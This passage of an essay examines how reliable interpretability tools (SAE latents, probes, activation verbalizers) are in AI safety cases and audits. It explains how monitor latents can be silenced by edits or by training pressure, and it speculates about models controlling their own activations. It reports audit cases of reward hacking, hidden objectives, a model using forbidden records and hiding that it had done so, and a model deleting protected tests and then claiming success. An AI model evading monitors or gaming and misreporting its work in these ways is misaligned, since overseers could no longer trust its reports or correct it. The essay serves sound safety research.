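Such a rule would prevent many false alarms about novels, but it gives an attacker a second way to suppress a real alarm. Besides silencing the intent latent, the attacker can switch on a fiction latent, which may require no search, only a request that begins "Write a story in which". The rule also misses more real cases when there is no attacker. If the intent latent misses 10% of real cases and a fiction latent wrongly fires in 10%, and these errors are independent, the alarm sounds in only 81% of real cases.

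### Users, training and the model itself

Three things could push a latent towards silence, and the editing experiments are informative about them to very different degrees.

Outside users can choose their words. Li and colleagues studied this situation, and their results apply to it almost directly, except that most users can't inspect the latents. The situation matters to a safety case against sabotage because a document or web page that a model reads can contain text written to mislead its monitors.

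The experiments change only the input, not the model's weights, so they don't measure how easily a model would learn during training to represent a harmful plan in a way that the dictionary misses. Researchers have repeatedly optimised against detectors that read activations and defeated them. Grosse therefore specifies that nobody may use the monitored latents in training. Critics add that developers must not use the readings to decide what to train on either, because that would indirectly bring back optimisation pressure against the monitor.

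This precaution is hard to reconcile with good practice in safety engineering. Feakins and colleagues criticise AI safety cases for concentrating on deployment, and want evidence from the whole life of a system to shape how developers build it. They argue that an aircraft is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its development, not because test planes didn't crash. By that standard, a developer who sees a worrying latent early in training should change the training. But each change made in response to a latent makes its later inactivity less informative, so the developer would need to keep some latents, or some other method, out of development and use them only for the final check.

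The model might also keep its own latents from activating. Researchers have long hoped that it can't. In a post on detecting models with hidden triggers, Anthropic researchers suggested that a deceptive model may find it very hard to avoid "thinking" about deception. Grosse's sketch depends on a related premise, that a model could not work out how to manipulate its own activations without a training signal to learn from. He considered such an ability far beyond what was plausible, but noted that a real safety case would have to justify the premise and that he had no clear picture of how to do that.

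Researchers can at least run a simple test of whether a model can control its own activations. One suggestion is to ask Claude to write a travel guide to San Francisco while activating its Golden Gate Bridge latent as little as possible, and to see whether larger models do better. A good test would require the guide to describe the bridge, since a model could otherwise pass by leaving it out. Success would show that the model has some control over its activations, though hiding a plan while carrying it out is presumably harder.

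The editing experiments have some bearing on this premise, because a model that reasons in writing produces part of its own input. Each sentence it writes affects the activations at later tokens, so it could in principle produce wordings that don't activate a given latent. Li and colleagues show that such wordings often exist close to ordinary text, but not that a model could find them. Their search used gradients and could check the latents after every attempt, while a deployed model has neither gradients nor that feedback. The most worrying possibility is that training, perhaps by accident, provides the missing feedback.

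### Listing everything a model represents

A developer could also try to make a claim about every unit in the model, rather than every input. In this approach, which researchers call enumerative safety, the developer lists everything the model represents and confirms that nothing on the list is dangerous. This is an example of what Google DeepMind's 2025 report on technical AGI safety (Shah et al.) treats as a safety case based on understanding, in which developers argue that a model is safe because they know how it works. Other safety cases rely on the model's lack of dangerous abilities, on outside controls or on the incentives that training gave it.

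If an enumeration of a model's mechanisms were complete, it would include any mechanism for sabotage, even one with a trigger so rare that no test had ever set it off. Editing the input would not remove the mechanism from the list, so adversarial fragility would matter less for enumeration than it does for a monitor.

However, current dictionaries are far from complete, as the missing London boroughs and the disagreement between training runs showed. A developer who finds no latent for sabotage therefore can't tell whether the model lacks the concept or the dictionary failed to capture it.

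A complete list would also not be enough on its own. Any capable model needs a concept of sabotage to discuss spy novels or to help a company protect itself, so the list would contain the concept whether or not the model was dangerous. The developer would have to show how the model uses the concept, either by understanding the computation that connects it to the model's actions or by watching when it becomes active. Watching would again rely on the encoder, which sometimes misses active concepts. Understanding the computation would avoid that problem, but nobody has come close to doing so for a whole language model.

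### What Anthropic's risk reports rely on

Under an early version of Anthropic's safety policy, the company would need progress in interpretability, along with alignment training and evaluations, before it could argue that an ASL-4 model would not undermine the company's safety measures. Anthropic's later risk reports rely mostly on evidence other than interpretability.

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that the risk of catastrophic sabotage by the company's models was very low but not negligible. Anthropic (2025) based this on Claude Opus 4's limited abilities, its apparent lack of consistent dangerous goals, its similarity to earlier models, and monitoring and security measures. Much of the evidence came from what the model did and wrote. In one test, the model had to complete a harmful side task undetected while working on an innocent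 one. When allowed to reason in writing first, it could not avoid mentioning the side task.

In the report, Anthropic treats evidence from inside the model as a fallback. It judges it very unlikely that Opus 4 was pretending to be less reliable than it was, partly because earlier models had similar weaknesses. Without those earlier models, Anthropic would have hoped to rely "somewhat more" on evidence from the model's internals.

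Training pressure can make monitors of written reasoning unreliable, as it can latents. Anthropic acknowledges that its training probably discouraged these models from revealing harmful information in their reasoning, and says it moved away from this practice with newer models. The report also expected that models in the fairly near future might be able to subvert many of its assessments on purpose, which makes Grosse's premise about self-manipulation harder to take for granted.

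The pilot's structure limits the damage that one unreliable method can do. *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (Bowman, 2025) reports that the pilot covered nine representative pathways to catastrophe and ended up with a few dozen small claims instead of a few large ones. If a latent that supports one of those claims proves unreliable, the others can still hold. This protection is only partial, because Anthropic thought that substantially weakening any of the four main supports could substantially increase the risk.

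Such reports are now a regular part of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which includes rules for their external review. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, had already reviewed a sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6. Its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found the evidence generally clear, though more analysis would help in some places. The first full report under the new policy, from February 2026, based its argument about sabotage on prior expectations and an assessment of the model's alignment. Interpretability is one of several methods that can contribute to such an assessment.

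Anthropic has since become less confident. In April 2026, it rated the risk from Claude Mythos Preview as very low but higher than for previous models. In August, it raised its risk estimate for misalignment in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company cited recent cybersecurity incidents, so its stated reason was how models had behaved rather than which latents had fired.

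The fragility of latents therefore does little to directly weaken the main arguments in these reports. It matters more for the arguments that might replace them. As models become more capable, it will be harder to argue that they are too unreliable to carry out sabotage, and a developer may want to rely more on evidence from their internals.

### Why behavioural tests are not enough either

In *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) examine 21 laws, guidelines and voluntary frameworks. They argue that many of these now call for evidence of things that behavioural tests can't establish, such as the absence of hidden objectives. A model that hides an objective whenever it is being tested produces the same results as a model that never had one, and more tests of the same kind can't separate the two. Developers might therefore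 need evidence about what the model is thinking. For narrower questions, such as whether a model has a particular ability or treats groups of people differently, Seth and Sankarapu consider behavioural tests adequate.

Their argument also counts against latents. If a model's harmful plans fall outside the dictionary, the latents for such plans stay inactive, just as they would in a model with no harmful plans. Seth and Sankarapu say the strongest objection to their proposal is that internal evidence might be just as fragile as the tests it supplements. They don't ask regulators to rely on SAEs, and they cite SAEs' poor results compared with probes. They propose combining three kinds of evidence: a probe, activation patching (which changes parts of the model's internal state to find the components that a behaviour depends on), and a comparison of the model before and after safety training.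 Agreement among the three would be stronger evidence than any one of them alone.

In the strongest result they cite, probes caught 95–99% of deceptive answers while flagging 1% of honest ones. On data like the test data, if such a probe didn't flag an answer, the odds that the answer was deceptive would fall by a factor of about 20 to 100, compared with about 10 for the invented latent in the earlier example. This is real evidence of absence, but it is still an average. The standard they propose for probes, an AUC of at least 0.95 on scenarios that the developer hasn't seen, is also an average. A probe could meet it and still miss every case of one unusual kind of concealment.

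Seth and Sankarapu think outside auditors could run probes and smaller patching experiments today on models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, but that full patching on models above 405 billion is still only a goal. They also want the evidence tested for resistance to manipulation, since developers will have a reason to train models that pass. If internal evidence can't be made reproducible, they say, regulators should ask developers to prove less. That seems better than a safety case whose central claim nobody can check.

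In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of mechanistic interpretability, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) also say that behavioural safety measures are not robust to failures such as deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developers' aims. Seth and Sankarapu hold that internal evidence is necessary for the most demanding claims, but Barez and colleagues list the question of when it is necessary as an open problem, along with adversarial robustness. They treat interpretability as one method among many, and say its risks include false confidence from partial understanding, failure in deployment and deliberate exploitation.

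Using several methods helps most when they fail for different reasons. A model that behaves well only during tests can pass a behavioural evaluation, but a latent might still fire. However, the edits that silenced latents in Li and colleagues' experiments usually left the topic of the model's summary unchanged, so a monitor reading the output would have noticed little difference. If behavioural monitoring misses 20% of sabotage attempts and latents miss 10%, the two together miss 2% when their errors are independent. They could miss as many as 10% if behavioural monitoring also misses the attempts that latents miss, and a model trying to avoid detection has good reason to choose those attempts.

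## What fragility means for audits

An alignment audit looks for hidden goals or unwanted behaviour in a model. Auditors can use latents to choose which transcripts to read, to help explain something the model has already done, or to support a report that nothing is wrong.

### Audits with a known answer

Researchers can test an auditing method by planting a flaw in a model and seeing whether auditors find it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to seek high scores without doing what the scores are meant to reward (reward hacking), and to conceal this objective. Four teams of human auditors investigated the model without knowing the objective, and three discovered it. But four teams are too few to show how much any one tool contributed, and a team can't repeat the exercise once it knows the answer.

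In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the human teams with an AI agent so they could run thousands of audits. They trained each copy of Llama 3.3 70B to have one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering every user, subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or hardcoding the answers to tests that a program is supposed to pass. They planted each behaviour by training on either conversations that demonstrated it or documents that described it, and used one of two methods to train the model not to confess. This produced 56 models (14 × 2 × 2).

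The agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with the target model and usually had one extra tool. At the end it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and the audit succeeded if any was right. With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The three best tools raised this to 52–58% without reading the model's internals. They used a second language model to write many varied prompts, such as the beginning of a document for the target to continue, and gave the agent all the results.

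Tools that read or alter internals did less well. On the models easiest to audit, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training against confession, they lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points. SAEs helped little on any type of model.

The SAE tool gave the agent roughly a summary of the model's state. Sheshadri and colleagues ran each model on 50 generic questions, listed the 50 most active latents at each token, and had a language model discard the tokens whose latents shared no theme. Fragility may have contributed to the poor results, since even replacing words with synonyms changes much of such a list, but there are simpler explanations. Generic questions may not trigger the planted behaviour. The SAEs were trained on the ordinary Llama model, so they may have had no latent for what the extra training added.

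The agent also failed to follow up on good evidence. On a model that hardcoded test answers, the SAE tool returned a directly relevant latent for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. The agent then asked general questions about puzzles and code, and never tried a problem that would have exposed the hardcoding.

Latents made a large difference in one case, where some models were sceptical of AI regulation only when discussing specific legislation. The agent discovered this in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with SAEs, because latents for AI governance and criticism of government led it to ask about AI policy. It succeeded in 15 of 16 runs with each of two of the tools that write varied prompts, and in 14 with activation oracles, which are language models trained to describe another model's activations in words. The latents therefore helped, but the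 agent didn't need them to discover the scepticism.

The benchmark's scoring is better suited to testing whether a tool gives useful leads than whether its findings are reliable. It doesn't penalize the agent for nine wrong guesses if the tenth is right, and all 56 models have something to find. The benchmark therefore can't show how often a tool would lead an auditor to accuse a harmless model, or whether an auditor who finds nothing should feel reassured.

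### A deception latent in a real audit

Anthropic's audits show how investigators use latents when nobody has planted the flaw. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes a case from the company's tests of the model that is much like that of the customer's chatbot.

The model used a tool that returned 492 as the answer to a maths problem. The correct answer was 491, and the model told the user that the tool had returned 491. Latents for bugs and deception fired, so the investigators asked whether the model was lying. They computed an attribution graph, which traces how units of a dictionary influence one another and the output. It indicated that the model had worked out 491 while reading the question, and that this answer had outcompeted the tool's answer when the model wrote its reply.

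Anthropic concluded that the model hadn't written 491 in order to deceive. But deception latents fired on the tokens after the answer. An activation oracle described the response at that point as deceptive, and when the investigators had the model write the user's next message, it produced replies such as "hmm, are you sure?" Most likely, the model gave the wrong report for an innocent reason and then represented it as misleading.

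An investigator who stopped at the first latent firing would have reached the wrong conclusion about the model's motive. The latents were still useful because they prompted the question. Their fragility mattered little, since the transcript clearly showed that the report was false and the investigators used other methods to find out why. The timing of a firing is also useful, because a latent that fires only after the answer can't have caused it.

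### Searching training transcripts for bad behaviour

Investigators have also used latents to search large numbers of transcripts. For Opus 4.6, they built pairs of texts with and without a concept such as deception to identify the relevant latents, which is safer than trusting automatic labels. They also confirmed that the SAE's reconstruction error and sparsity stayed stable on other versions of the model from the same training run. This shows that the SAE still fitted the activations in general, but a single latent could start missing its concept without much effect on either measure.

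Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes a larger version of this search. The investigators sampled transcripts during training and recorded each chosen latent's highest value. They flagged a transcript if that value was in the top 1% relative to a comparison set. Claude then grouped the flagged transcripts and removed groups in which the model was only reading about the concept or writing fiction. People reviewed the most worrying groups that remained.

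A threshold like this guarantees false alarms. Some transcripts are always in the top 1%, so a latent for something the model never does would still flag about 1 in 100 ordinary transcripts. A flag is therefore a way to rank transcripts, and the real evidence comes from reading them. In one flagged transcript, a latent for strategic manipulation fired while the model searched the computer's files for how its task would be scored. The model eventually found the grading criteria. A reader can confirm the search and its result from the commands the model ran.

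By June 2026, SAEs had a smaller role. For the model described in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, probes ran on every transcript during most of the later training and flagged transcripts for investigators. The investigators then mainly used a natural language autoencoder to describe the activations in sentences. Probes can also have misleading labels. One trained to detect boredom flagged a transcript in which the model took a task's reference solution from the project's history and presented its work as ordinary engineering. The flag was very useful for finding this behavior, but it was poor evidence that the model was bored.

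### Tracing a claim about unspoken test awareness

Auditors worry about evaluation awareness, in which a model recognises that it is being tested, because a model might behave well only when it expects a test. The evidence for it in Anthropic's models came partly from latents at first, but soon came from other tools.

In Opus 4.6, latents selected for this concept fired correctly on about 1 in 1,000 of the training transcripts that investigators monitored. The investigators read the examples and found that the label fit. In one, the model wondered whether an increasingly emotional conversation was "a social engineering test". But the model usually stated its suspicion in writing, so a careful reader could have found these cases without the latents. The figure also excludes cases the latents missed. If they fired on half of the transcripts in which the model suspected a test, the true rate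 would be 1 in 500, and if they fired on a tenth, it would be 1 in 100.

Anthropic used an activation oracle to look for awareness of being tested that the model didn't put into words. The investigators gave the model a contrived test of whether it would commit blackmail and took 50 random tokens from each response. The oracle described the activation at each token, and another model checked whether any description mentioned a test. A response counted as aware if at least one did. By this measure, unspoken awareness was very common.

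Counting a response as aware if the oracle mentions a test on any token is reliable only if the error rate per token is very low. If the oracle wrongly mentions a test on 1% of tokens and its errors are independent, then checking 50 tokens per response would count about 39% (1 − 0.99⁵⁰) of unaware responses as aware.

The investigators used steering to test whether awareness affected behaviour. They recorded activations on a sentence saying that the assistant was being tested and on a similar one saying that it was having a conversation, then used the difference as the steering direction, so this step didn't use an SAE latent either. Suppressing this direction made the model mention tests less often and moderately increased misaligned behaviour in simulated audits. Control directions from unrelated pairs, such as a train arriving and a train leaving, had much smaller effects, as did three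 other directions related to tests or fiction. On the blackmail test, misaligned behaviour stayed near zero throughout.

Anthropic concluded that the model may be somewhat more likely to help with harmful requests in realistic settings than in tests, but that checking whether a request is a test may also be part of how it detects misuse. If so, suppressing the direction would damage a safeguard that also works in ordinary use.

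The investigation of Mythos Preview used a newer version of the oracle, which Anthropic calls an activation verbalizer. In simulated audits, the turns in which it found signs that the model was aware of being tested, together with the few in which the model mentioned a test openly, made up 7.6% of the total. In transcripts of employees' coding sessions, the share was about 0.3%, so the verbalizer doesn't flag test awareness indiscriminately. It could still make more mistakes in audits, because audits are more dramatic than ordinary coding. A probe for the same concept agreed only weakly with the verbalizer, so the investigators had the most confidence in transcripts that both methods flagged.

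The case for unspoken awareness in these two models therefore rests on sentences generated from activations, on a probe and on steering. The one-word attacks on SAEs don't directly weaken it. But the verbalizer that generates the sentences can invent details, and a search could presumably find edits that change what it writes.

### When silence counts as good news

Anthropic's investigators have sometimes treated inactive latents as reassuring. For example, Opus 4.6 refused to help make safety tests look more realistic, saying that this would undermine the tests. The request was meant to improve them, so the investigators worried that the stated reason was a cover story. The only latents for concealment or false excuses that they found active when the model refused were some that the user's request had already activated.

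This is weak evidence of sincerity. The investigators didn't say how often deception latents fire when the model does invent an excuse. Some were already active before the model answered, because the request was about hiding the signs of a test. If the model had then been deceptive, those latents could have stayed active and the investigators would have seen no change. Latents for harmful and illegal requests also fired before the model replied, which is stronger evidence. It suggests that the model misread the request, which would explain the refusal without an invented excuse.

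In an episode from Mythos Preview, the absence of a warning signal was more informative. The model had instructions not to read certain database records that contained the answer to its task. Its search was too broad and returned the answer, which it used without saying so. It also widened its confidence interval to look less suspicious. No worrying latents fired while it wrote the search, which Anthropic took as evidence that the search was accidental. Once the answer appeared, latents for cheating and for having privileged information fired strongly.

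The later firings are a partial control because they show that the dictionary could detect cheating in this transcript. But planning to see a forbidden record might activate different latents from exploiting one that is already on the screen. The investigators could help settle this by having the model plan such a search and checking which latents fire.

Another episode shows that failing to find a relevant SAE latent can mislead auditors. Mythos Preview deleted a file of tests that it had been instructed not to modify, then reported success without mentioning the deletion. The investigators found no latent for awareness of a grader, but the verbalizer's descriptions mentioned a grader on about 10% of tokens, including a worry about being "penalized for deleting tests". They trusted the verbalizer and suspected that their SAE was too small to have learned the concept. If they had used only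 the SAE, they would have had no reason to think it had missed anything.

The verbalizer may have been partly repeating the context, because the instructions mentioned rewards. But the problem came up again with the next model. Investigators tried to measure awareness of graders with SAEs and couldn't, though a natural language autoencoder and contrastive probes both detected it. The SAEs missed it even though no one had edited the text to fool them. Anthropic suggests that the dictionary had no suitable latent or that its method of interpreting latents was inadequate, perhaps because the concept combines several simpler ones.

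### Reference feature atlases

A list of latents is hard to judge without knowing what is normal for other models. Wu and Che (2026), in *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, proposed in July to train one dictionary on several reference models at once and reuse it in every audit. The reference models read the same text, and a shared encoder turns their activations into a single list of latents, z_A. For a new model with activation h, the auditor fits only a matrix D that predicts h from z_A. This leaves a remainder:

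r = h − D z_A

Wu and Che then train a second SAE on r, which is meant to capture whatever sets the new model apart.

An atlas latent fires because of what the reference models compute, since the encoder doesn't receive the new model's activations. Wu and Che accept that a firing is therefore not enough to support a claim about the new model. An attack on the atlas could also make an ordinary concept look peculiar to the new model. Suppose an edit silences an atlas latent whose value was 2 but leaves the new model's activation unchanged. D z_A then loses twice that latent's column of D, and r gains the same amount. Wu and Che didn't test the atlas on paraphrases or adversarial edits.

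They tested it on versions of Mistral and Qwen with three planted objectives, including promoting a fictional dessert and defending an ancient theory of planetary motion. They ranked the second SAE's latents by how much more active each was on transcripts showing the objective, and a latent for the objective came first in every run. On Mistral, the best relevant latent ranked 12th on average in an ordinary SAE and 9th in a crosscoder.

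This result is promising for describing an objective, but it doesn't show that the method can discover one. Someone must separate the transcripts that show the objective from those that don't before the ranking can be done, and anyone with the sorted transcripts could find the dessert by reading them. Part of the advantage may come from training the second SAE on those transcripts.

Steering against the top latents reduced the planted behaviour from 100% of answers to none. The behaviour never appeared on unrelated prompts, with or without steering, so this control can't show that steering left the rest of the model's behaviour intact. The authors acknowledge that the intervention can make answers generic.

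The remainder also contains whatever the atlas reconstructs badly. By one measure, the atlas left 31–53% of the variance unexplained even in its own reference models, and 59% in Mistral when Mistral was the new model. A latent in the remainder may therefore reflect poor reconstruction rather than anything unusual about the model. An audit can also miss problems that the reference models share. If they all flatter their users, flattery may never appear in the remainder. An auditor who finds nothing there can conclude only that the new model resembles the reference models in the respects that the atlas covers.

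### Why leads can tolerate more errors

Suppose an auditor has 10,000 transcripts, and the model deceives someone in 20 of them. A latent fires on 10 of the 20 and on 1% of the others. The auditor reads the transcripts where it fires, about 110 in total, and finds 10 cases of deception, whereas 110 transcripts chosen at random would probably contain none.

Now suppose the latent is more fragile and fires on only 4 of the 20. The auditor reads about 104 transcripts, finds 4 cases and misses 16. Those 4 transcripts still prove that the model sometimes deceives people, and the proof doesn't depend on the latent because the auditor has read them.

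If the auditor instead reports that the unflagged transcripts are clean, the report is wrong about 10 transcripts in the first case and 16 in the second. The auditor would find errors in a list of leads while working through it, but would have to search separately for these errors by reading a random sample of the unflagged transcripts. A sample of 100 would most likely contain no deception.

False leads also waste the auditor's time. In the example, the auditor reads about 100 wrongly flagged transcripts. At six minutes each, that takes ten hours for one latent, and an audit may use dozens. Someone who can choose the model's inputs could also add text that makes the latents fire, to hide real cases among false ones.

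A false lead can also distract an auditor from a better line of inquiry. Sheshadri and colleagues gave some agents summaries of earlier automated tests. Agents that read them questioned the target model about a third as often as agents with only chat, and half of them asked about ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation. Other agents could see how the target answered when the researchers steered it towards honesty. The steered models often confessed to faults they didn't have, and the agents' success rate fell from 35.5% to 22.3%. Neither tool used an SAE, but a latent that fires for the wrong reason could mislead an auditor in the same way.

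The agents were fairly weak investigators, and people might abandon a false lead sooner than they did. But labels can mislead people too. Someone who has just seen a "deception" latent fire may read an ambiguous answer about a fee as a lie. One precaution is to have a second person judge the transcript without seeing the latents.

### What an auditor should report

Wu and Che include a template for audit findings. It asks for the claim, the latents and the texts that activate them, the behaviour, the effect of an intervention, and the scope of the audit. This is a good start, but it doesn't ask for error rates or for the effects of rewording. It also suits positive findings better than reports that nothing is wrong. The evidence an auditor needs depends on how the latent is used:

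| Use of the latent | What the auditor should report |
|---|---|
| Choosing transcripts to read | How many latents and transcripts the auditor searched, and what share of the flagged transcripts were real cases |
| Explaining a behaviour already found | When the latent fired, how often it fires on similar innocent texts, an intervention, and the result of a second method |
| Estimating how common something is | False alarms and misses on similar data, including after paraphrase |
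| Supporting a report that nothing is wrong | Misses on known cases, before and after paraphrase and search; misses shared with a second method; and whether training used the latent |

**Error rates on similar data** reveal a wrong label or a latent that fails in the setting under audit. An auditor of the refund chatbot would need known cases of deceptive and honest answers about fees, in the languages customers use. A score measured on English web pages would not have revealed that the "living room" latent fails in French. The auditor should also report the sample size, since even 30 hits out of 30 are consistent with a miss rate of almost 10%.

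Paraphrases show whether a reading depends on the exact words. The auditor should reword each known case several times, confirm that the deception is still there, and report how often the latent still fires. Reporting how far the latent's input was above the cutoff also helps. If the latent usually clears the cutoff by a tiny amount, the auditor can lower the cutoff and see how many more false alarms this causes.

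Auditors need to search for edits that silence a latent when somebody has a reason to hide the behaviour and can influence the text. This search reveals weaknesses that random paraphrases miss. The results mean little without details of the search, such as how many tokens it could change, how long it ran, and whether it could inspect the latents. The auditor should also try the same number of random changes. If random changes silence the latent almost as often as the search does, the latent is unreliable even without an attacker.

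**A second method**, such as a probe, may detect a concept that has no latent in the SAE's dictionary, as happened with awareness of graders. A second SAE, trained from a different random start, helps identify errors that come from one encoder. The auditor should report how many known cases both methods missed, because a shared weakness, such as relying on the word "scam", can also make their scores correlate.

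**An intervention** tests whether the behaviour depends on the latent's direction. The auditor should both strengthen and suppress the latent, by several amounts, and compare the results with those from steering along a random direction. In one session, Mythos Preview searched for passwords and other credentials that it wasn't supposed to have. Strengthening a latent for unsafe and risky code stopped the search because the model refused to continue. Suppressing the latent also reduced the search, because the model worked on the task by ordinary means. An auditor who tried only one of these would have misunderstood what the latent does. Steering doesn't test whether a latent fires, so it adds little support to a report that nothing is wrong.

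**The training history** shows whether the developer has taught the model to avoid the measurement. Anthropic states that it never used latents or probe scores as a direct training signal for these models, but it did sometimes fix training problems that the monitoring had uncovered. Such fixes can indirectly teach the model to avoid the measurement, so an auditor should ask how many the developer made and which latents prompted them. Anthropic answers this in part for awareness of graders, saying that it made no changes to training in direct response to its concerns. If a "deception" latent has prompted many changes to the training data, the auditor needs to measure that latent's error rates again on new cases.
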